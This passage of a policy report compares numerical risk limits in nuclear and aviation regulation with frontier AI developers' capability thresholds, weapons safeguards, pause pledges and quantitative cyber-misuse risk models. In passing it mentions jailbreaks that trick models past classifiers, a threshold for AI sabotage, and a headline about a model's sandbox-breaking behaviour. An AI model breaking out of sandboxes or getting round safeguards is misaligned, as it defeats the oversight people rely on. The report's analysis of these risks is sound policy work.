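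| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The grid connection fails | 1 in 20 per year |
| Generator A fails to start | 1 in 50 each time |
| Generator B fails to start | 1 in 50 each time |
| The crew can't restore cooling in time | 1 in 5 each time |

The core is damaged only if all four events happen, so the analyst multiplies the four figures: 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.000004, or 1 in 250,000 a year. This is 4% of the core damage limit. In a full assessment, the analyst adds up the frequencies of many such sequences, then estimates how often the containment would fail and how many people the release would harm.

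The multiplication assumes that the two generators fail independently. If they share a fuel tank, contaminated fuel could stop both. If that happens on 1 attempt in 1,000, the chance of losing both generators rises from 4 to 14 in 10,000, and the estimate for core damage rises to about 1 in 71,000 a year.

Leaving out a branch can distort the estimate far more. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and drowns both generators, and that the crew fails to restore cooling half the time. The flood alone would then damage the core once in 2,000 years, five times the limit for the whole plant. An analyst who left it out would report that the reactor easily met the limit. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's grid connection and a tsunami then flooded most of its generators.

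The method lets regulators estimate the frequency of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Operators can count power cuts and test generators hundreds of times, so those two inputs are based on observation. They have much less evidence about extreme floods or how a crew behaves in an emergency, and multiplying the probabilities together does not correct for that.

### One in a billion per flight hour

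In aviation, the regulators' limit comes from dividing up a total. Sassofia (2024), a training company, restates the reasoning in the European guidance, and the International Federation of Airworthiness supplies the last step:

1. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrical power. New designs should do no worse, so all systems together may cause one serious accident per 10 million hours.
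3. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 different failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. With equal shares, each may occur once per billion hours.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives a different starting point of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, which would make the target of one per 10 million a deliberate fourfold improvement. Both accounts give the same limit, but they differ on whether it preserved or raised the existing level of safety.

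This is a risk budget, with a total and an allocation rule. Every failure condition gets the same share, however hard it is to prevent, with no grandfathering for older or less reliable kinds of equipment. But the count of 100 is a convention. If an aircraft had 200 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the rule would allow its systems twice the intended total risk.

The budget is also a rate, so the number of accidents it allows grows with traffic, whereas a carbon budget doesn't grow when more companies start to emit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours in their lifetime accumulates 60 million hours. In those hours, a single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times, but 100 such conditions would together produce about six accidents.

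FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies the same figure in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. It sets a limit for each level of severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
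| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limits are stated as "about" a given figure, so for the two most severe levels the FAA may accept a result up to three times that figure, and sometimes more.

Besides meeting the number, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is, apart from narrow exceptions such as a failure that is physically implausible. The FAA also restricts hidden faults, which can sit undetected until a second failure makes them dangerous. Its guidance includes a worked example of an invented system with seven catastrophic combinations of failures. Their probabilities add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, so the total passes. The design still fails,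 partly because maintenance staff check for one hidden fault only every 1,000 hours, which gives a 4 in 1,000 chance that it is present, when the FAA allows 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would bring that fault within the limit.

### Britain's three regions

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, uses two limits with a wide space between them. The figures usually quoted for a person's yearly risk of death are these:

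| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk there |

The public gets a limit ten times stricter than workers because other people impose the risk on them.

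"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that a company has to keep making improvements until the next one would cost far more than its safety benefit is worth. Suppose an improvement would prevent 0.3 deaths over a plant's life, and preventing one death is valued at £2 million. The benefit is £600,000. The company would have to make the improvement if it cost £500,000, and might have to even if it cost £1 million, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not yet disproportionate. It could refuse if the improvement cost £20 million.

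Behrens and Özcan explain that a nuclear operator makes this argument in a safety case, a document that lists the hazards and shows how the operator has reduced them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees British nuclear plants, judges each case individually.

ALARP requires more of companies that can do more. Under the SBTi's rules, company B could stop at the minimum cut, but under ALARP a British plant safely below the intolerable limit still has to consider every affordable improvement. The NRC's 1983 trial policy, by contrast, called for no further weighing of costs and benefits once a plant met all the goals. The disadvantage of the British approach is that an outsider can't tell from a number alone whether a company has done enough.

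Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people die at once. If a chemical works has 10,000 neighbours, and an explosion once in 1,000 years would kill 100 of them at random, each neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, well inside the tolerable region. The HSE therefore has a separate criterion, usually quoted as follows: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The explosion in this example is five times as frequent as that criterion allows.

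The US NRC's advisory committee made a similar proposal in 1980, giving extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths. The final goals do not include this weighting. According to the committee, even the cancer goal concerns individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people are affected. A reactor near a city can therefore pass with the same figures as one near a village.

### How the estimates compare with experience

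Core-damage accidents have been too rare to test whether reactors meet the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The United States has had about 100 working reactors since 1986, or roughly 4,000 reactor-years, without another such accident. If the true rate were exactly at the benchmark, the expected number of accidents over that period would be 0.4, and the chance of seeing none would be 67%. If the true rate were three times as high, the chance of seeing none would still be 30%.

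The worldwide record looks worse. Over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, five large power reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, about two and a half times the American benchmark. But Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the NRC would never have licensed, and the three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so counting all five as independent events overstates how informative the record is.

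Estimates for individual plants have also been unstable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's risk studies, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had proved much less reliable in practice than estimated. These discrepancies support the NRC's decision not to license a plant based on a single number.

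Aviation has far more experience to draw on. *Ten Million to One* (Darby, 2012) reported 0.96 fatal accidents per 10 million flights in 2011 for the member states of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If flights averaged two hours, this was about 0.5 fatal accidents per 10 million flight hours from all causes, half of what the budget allows for system failures alone. However, one good year in one region is limited evidence, and the budget also counts serious non-fatal accidents.

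EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports three fatal accidents in Europe in 2024, the most in recent years, each with one death. EU airlines and other commercial operators made more than 7.7 million flights. If we again assume two hours per flight, the systems budget would allow about 1.5 serious accidents over those flights, so regulators can check the total against a few years of records. They can't do this for a single failure condition, because European operators would need about 65 years at that level of traffic to fly a billion hours. The evidence for each share of the budget therefore comes from component failure rates and engineering analysis.

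Fukushima also drew attention to a gap in the NRC's goals, which cover deaths but not land that people have to abandon. NRC staff had raised this in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and again in 2000, though they thought the models too weak for a numerical goal. After Fukushima, the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changing its regulatory framework, but the commissioners chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead. A reactor can still meet both health goals even if its expected accidents would empty the surrounding towns, as long as residents evacuate in time.

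### Failures that nobody listed

Critics object that a very small calculated probability covers only the failures that analysts thought of. A rate of one in a billion can give a false sense of precision if there is a one in a hundred chance that the analysis omits something important.

Regulators largely accept that risk analysis has limits. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee wrote of its "inevitable incompleteness" and said that it was fundamentally unable to produce precise values. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. It also treats the quality of a plant's management as a major uncertainty, one that analysts can't quantify the way they quantify equipment.

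The committee answered that regulators and companies make more balanced and consistent decisions with such estimates than without them, as long as they add safety margins. The NRC also requires several independent barriers, a principle known as defence in depth, so that a plant has some protection even against unforeseen failures. The committee also supported capping each issue's share of any numerical goal at about 10%, which limits the effect of a mistake about one hazard.

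In aviation, the FAA's 1982 guidance based approval on the judgement of its own pilots and engineers, supplemented by analysis. The 2024 version says that numbers alone are generally not enough when a failure would be catastrophic. It also acknowledges that nobody can exhaustively test a complex, highly connected system. The FAA therefore accepts evidence that the manufacturer followed a rigorous development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would be worse.

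These safeguards depend on people applying them well. In the Boeing 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could trigger software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly. In response, Congress passed a law in 2020 instructing the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA's new guidance carries out that instruction. The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise a warning and can cope with the workload, the analysis may treat the correct response as certain.

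## Capability-linked safeguard levels as a test of sufficiency

Nuclear and aviation regulators start with a level of harm that the public will tolerate and work back to a limit on a reactor or aircraft. Under most AI safety frameworks, the developer starts instead by naming a dangerous ability, and promises stronger protections for any model that has it.

### How a dangerous ability leads to a safeguard

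Suppose a developer worries that someone with a biology degree could use its model to make a known disease agent. It would go through four steps:

1. *Threat model.* The developer works out who might do this and what stops them today. Here the obstacle is practical know-how, which an amateur can't easily get from textbooks.
2. *Capability threshold.* It defines the level of ability at which a model would remove that obstacle, for example by coaching an amateur through the laboratory work.
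3. *Evaluations.* It tests new models for that ability.
4. *Safeguards.* If a model has the ability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer adds the promised protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model.

The tests are indirect because nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes trials that measured how much the model helped people trying to work out how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic also gave the model virology problems and tested whether it could get around the screening of DNA orders. The results did not rule out dangerous help, so Anthropic released the model with its stricter safeguards.

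An engineer would also want a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the margin at a sixfold increase in training between the model tested and a dangerous one. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. It dropped the figure because the science of evaluation could not yet support it.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Some details of OpenAI's rules come from its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

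| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; possible sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" (the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm) and "Critical" (it could open new ones) | "Critical capability levels" for each type of risk, plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
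| Duty on reaching one | Carry out the company's plan for that threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Put mitigation plans into effect and decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | The company itself |

All three link duties to abilities, but not to the same ones. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy has none. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that a coming model might have reached the higher of its thresholds.

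Critics of each framework make a similar complaint about its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that OpenAI does not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide, so the framework commits the company to little. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the new tracked levels but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

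### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| Type of weapon | Known types that could cause catastrophic damage | New types that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
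| Ability required | The model gives significant help with making or obtaining the weapon and using it | The model can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom the team would otherwise need |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep its current protections or improve on them | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers on the threat |
| Its recommendation for the whole industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |

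During 2026 Anthropic repeatedly found that its strongest models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it called the CB-2 finding for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same findings for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

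Most of the published evidence about CB-2 comes from experts' judgement of trial projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from tests in which specialists used Mythos 5.2, released in November, on one task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

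Other results suggested the opposite. No submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overrated the novelty of its ideas and misjudged which technical details mattered, which are judgements a team would want a leading specialist to make.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but he asks what higher number would have changed the finding. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 contains no such number. If the next model saves 30 working days and scores 4 out of 10, an assessor will have no published limit to compare those results with. The steelmaker in the earlier example had a limit of 1.56 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and anyone with its accounts could check whether it met that limit.

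These tests are also hard for outsiders to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of expert labour. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

### The safeguards that followed

Anthropic releases each of its strongest models in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, is mainly for vetted organisations. Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. It also treated a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having reached CB-1 and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as the earlier Claude Opus 5.

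The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and Opus 5 answers instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the requests that now get through are harmless, but we can't tell that from the number of blocks alone.

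Anthropic also tries to defeat its own classifiers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the company's goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. Anthropic compared an automated system with several months of outsiders' reports and declared the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. Attaining this goal does not show whether the classifiers would stop a well-funded weapons programme.

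### A threshold that moved

Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5. The earlier wording covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. Under the new wording, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can replace a scarce specialist.

The wording could matter for a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers but could not replace a specialist. Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that such a model did not meet the earlier definition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help create a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification that better reflects the threat it is worried about. The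 new definition is more precise, but it also appears harder to meet.

### What the levels lack as a benchmark

Capability thresholds use a model's abilities to determine which safeguards it needs, much as a sector pathway uses a steelmaker's emissions per tonne of steel to determine how far it must cut them. This is more useful than a general promise to be careful, because an outsider can at least ask whether the developer ran the tests and added the safeguards. But the two methods differ on all five requirements for an external benchmark.

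| Requirement | Emissions pathway for steel | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| A collective goal | Governments' temperature limit | Each developer's own view of which harms are intolerable |
| A quantity that adds up | Tonnes of CO2 | Levels of ability, which nobody can add together |
| Evidence linking it to the goal | Warming per tonne of CO2 | Expert judgement, with no stated frequency of harm |
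| An allocation rule | The formula for each company's target | None |
| An independent judge | SBTi Services | The developer, sometimes with comments from outside reviewers |

The missing evidence is the most serious weakness. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of every 100 people who seek help with a weapon. It lets through one person every two years if 50 try each year, but 50 people a year if 5,000 try. To judge whether the classifier is enough, an assessor would also need to know how often such help leads to an attack, how many people an attack would kill and how much of that risk society accepts. Anthropic's thresholds specify none of these. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic described that model's remaining risk as "very low but not negligible", which an assessor can't compare with a limit.

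Anthropic's policy provides a rough benchmark in its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-1, the company expects to meet the recommended standard continuously. For CB-2, the recommendation would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand most attacks by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not commit to that level in its own plan for CB-2, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

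Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reasonably concludes that if the recommendations describe what safety takes, anything less is insufficient. This is the closest an assessor can get to finding insufficiency from the policy itself. The recommendations are still not an external benchmark, because Anthropic wrote them and can change them. If Anthropic set them too low, meeting them would be little evidence of sufficiency.

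### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviewers may also assess the reasoning in Anthropic's regular risk reports and publish their disagreements, but they can't overrule the company.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI makes two years' worth of progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, in a way that points to still faster progress. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, two normal years' progress multiplies it by 81.

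In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, this would multiply the scale of training by about 76 instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted report.

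On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It has not said which models those are or how much acceleration it expects. METR's separate assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it to avoid helping other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public cannot check either organisation's conclusion.

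Anthropic had also narrowed this threshold in July, specifying that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace but AI tools kept it level, the threshold would remain unmet even though the tools had doubled the pace. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify progress that feeds on itself, whereas a steady trend might just continue.

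### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy had a firm consequence for missing safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models past the automated-research threshold:

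- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

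Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Its November finding suggests it expects to build a model past the threshold, so any duty to delay may now depend mostly on how far ahead of competitors it thinks it is. Anthropic was still working out the implications when it announced the finding. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that it was also considering another change to the policy, to preserve human control over the development of its models.

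Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, those developers would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also found lists of future safeguards too rigid, because it could not specify in advance which tests or protections it would need. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

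Critics reply that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, which made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He credits the company with announcing the change openly. In a companion article, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

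Anthropic's argument is strongest where a pause would let a less careful company take the lead. But Anthropic itself judges when that is the case, and its competitors can reason the same way. If three developers are equally advanced and each will pause only when it is clearly ahead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer a joint delay. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would help only if those competitors could prove how careful they were.

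Under the old pledge, too, Anthropic decided which safeguards were adequate, so the pledge was not an external test of sufficiency. The new policy weakens the consequence of falling short but requires Anthropic to disclose more about any shortfall. The company's risk reports must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether it meets the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

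### Whether common thresholds would be enough

Developers could agree on one set of thresholds, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of the largest belong. A developer could then no longer redefine a threshold alone shortly before a release, and outsiders could compare models tested in the same way. A common set could also fill gaps in individual companies' policies. Of the 12 policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveyed, eight included conditions for halting development, nine included a schedule for testing, and only seven covered how to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

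A common minimum for safeguards would also help because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and a skilled attacker needs 10 hours to break the first developer's safeguards, 40 hours to break the second's and 200 hours to break the third's. The attacker will choose the model that takes 10 hours, so the strongest safeguards add little protection. A common minimum of 40 hours would make the attack take four times as long, even if the most careful developer relaxed its safeguards to the minimum.

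This supports Anthropic's view that the whole industry's safeguards matter more than one company's. But the example doesn't show that 40 hours is enough. Developers might choose that figure because two of the three could already meet it. The SBTi's old 7% rule for value-chain emissions was a common standard too, and validators applied it for years although no emissions pathway supported it.

An industry body would also let companies write the test they face. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. These third parties could reject a weak argument, which no outside reviewer can do now. But to measure how far a safeguard falls short, they would still need a limit on the harm, such as how often society will tolerate an attack that kills thousands of people.

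## Risk thresholds as a test of sufficiency for AI developers

A risk threshold is a limit of this kind. It sets how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people by no more than one in 10,000. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed such limits for AI developers in a 2024 paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They pointed out that developers accept some risk whenever they release a powerful model, but none seemed to have a clear limit on how much.

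Developers mostly set capability thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause great harm. Koessler and colleagues want them to ask how likely the harm is, too. That depends on how many people would try to cause it, whether they could get the model, and how well society is defended. A developer that ignores these factors can set its threshold too strictly or too loosely.

Unlike capability thresholds, a risk limit set by governments would also provide a collective goal and a quantity that assessors can add up across different abilities, such as expected deaths or damage.

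### A worked example

In the simplest approach, the developer applies a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and comparing it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again.

Suppose a government says that no model may add more than $100 million a year to the damage from ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. A developer makes these estimates for its new model:

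| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ransomware attempts per year | 20,000 |
| Share of attempts in which attackers use the model | 10% |
| Added chance of success when they use it | 2 percentage points (from 3% to 5%) |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million |

Attackers use the model in 2,000 attempts, and 2% of those succeed only because of it. Those 40 extra successful attacks cause $40 million of damage, so the model passes the test. This figure includes only the model's marginal risk, which is the damage it adds to what attackers would do without it.

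The developer knows little about two of these inputs. Criminals don't report which tools they use, and a test on a practice network only partly resembles an attack on a real company. If experts think the share could be from 3% to 30%, and the added chance from 0.6 to 6 percentage points, each input has a tenfold range. The table shows the extra damage per year for each combination.

| Share of attempts using the model | 0.6 points added | 2 points added | 6 points added |
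|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.6 million | $12 million | $36 million |
| 10% | $12 million | $40 million | $120 million (over the limit) |
| 30% | $36 million | $120 million (over the limit) | $360 million (over the limit) |

When two estimates each span a tenfold range, the result spans a hundredfold range. A developer that wants to release the model and a critic who wants to stop the release can therefore both defend their verdicts with figures the experts consider plausible.

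Leaving a factor out of the formula can matter just as much. The calculation assumes that the model does not change how often people attack. If the model saves its users enough time to make twice as many attempts, they make 4,000 attempts at a 5% success rate and succeed 200 times, compared with 60 successes in 2,000 attempts without the model. The model then adds $140 million of damage, which exceeds the limit even though all four original estimates were right.

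### Why the proposal favours indirect use

Koessler and colleagues prefer to use the limit indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. The developer builds a risk model, which traces how an AI's abilities could lead to harm. It uses this model to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down.

In the ransomware example, this means working backwards. With 20,000 attempts, a 10% share and $1 million per attack, the extra damage reaches $100 million when the model adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. The developer makes that 5-point increase its capability threshold. It also plans a safeguard for any model that reaches the threshold, such as controls that would deny three quarters of these attackers access to the model and so cut the extra damage to $25 million.

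From then on, the developer only has to test whether a model has the ability. Koessler and colleagues favour this approach because such tests are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. Even so, by the usual statistical standards, testers would need more than 300 simulated attacks with the model, and as many without it, to reliably distinguish a success rate of 8% from one of 3%.

Uncertainty about risk still affects where the developer sets the capability threshold. The threshold should be 5 points if attackers use the model in 10% of attempts, 1.7 points if they use it in 30%, and almost 17 points if they use it in 3%. But the developer makes these assumptions before it has a finished model to sell, so outsiders have time to challenge them.

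Koessler and colleagues don't want the limit alone to settle a decision until risk estimates improve. An estimate above the limit might oblige the developer to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto. The developer could also keep a capability threshold that was too loose according to its own risk model, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it weakens the limit as a test of sufficiency, because a developer that may set aside any estimate it doubts is largely judging itself.

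Other experts are just as wary of a strict rule. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, carried out in autumn 2024, 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They were evenly split on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (an average rating of 0). They agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22) and, less strongly, that developers should use them to set capability thresholds (0.56), the use Koessler and colleagues prefer. Respondents from companies were neutral on setting capability thresholds this way (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70).

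### What counts towards the limit

Whoever sets a limit also has to say which harms count towards it. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the sum of the old limits. If a government set separate limits of $100 million each for damage from ransomware, fraud and espionage, a developer could add $300 million of damage in total and still meet every limit.

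Koessler and colleagues suggest that setting the limit over 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but this would exclude harm from a group that needed several years to build a biological weapon. Because people use these models all over the world, the limit may have to cover harm anywhere. It also has to specify which causes of harm count. For example, it could include harm by criminals who use the model but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

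The limit should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase, even when it covers only the risk that AI adds. According to the paper, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### What happened when experts estimated the risk

Researchers have since tried to do such calculations using real estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

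Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. The team first estimated the damage if attackers made little or no use of AI. Estimators then judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given task from one of two public tests of hacking skill.

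Human experts made these judgements for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The specialists discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each person had 50 best guesses to make in each round.

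The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed maximum. They also disagreed more about quantities when the AI model could solve harder tasks. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are most likely to come near a limit.

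Experts with unusual views did not always recognise how uncertain they were. The team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some hardly widened their ranges at all. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

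For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates by playing five invented specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the AI's estimates with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the AI's.

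The human estimates also had a long tail of very bad outcomes, which pulled the average above the middle half of the results. A limit would therefore have to specify which figure it applies to, such as the median or the average. If nine of ten equally credible estimates of a model's extra damage are $40 million and the tenth is $1 billion, the median is $40 million, which is within a $100 million limit, but the average is $136 million, which exceeds it.

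In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated total risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it fell. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the AI estimator predicted that such tools would hinder skilled attackers. The estimator's ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average, so at least part of the fall may come from the method. The two hacking tests also don't measure a model's skill at tricking people, which many attacks depend on.

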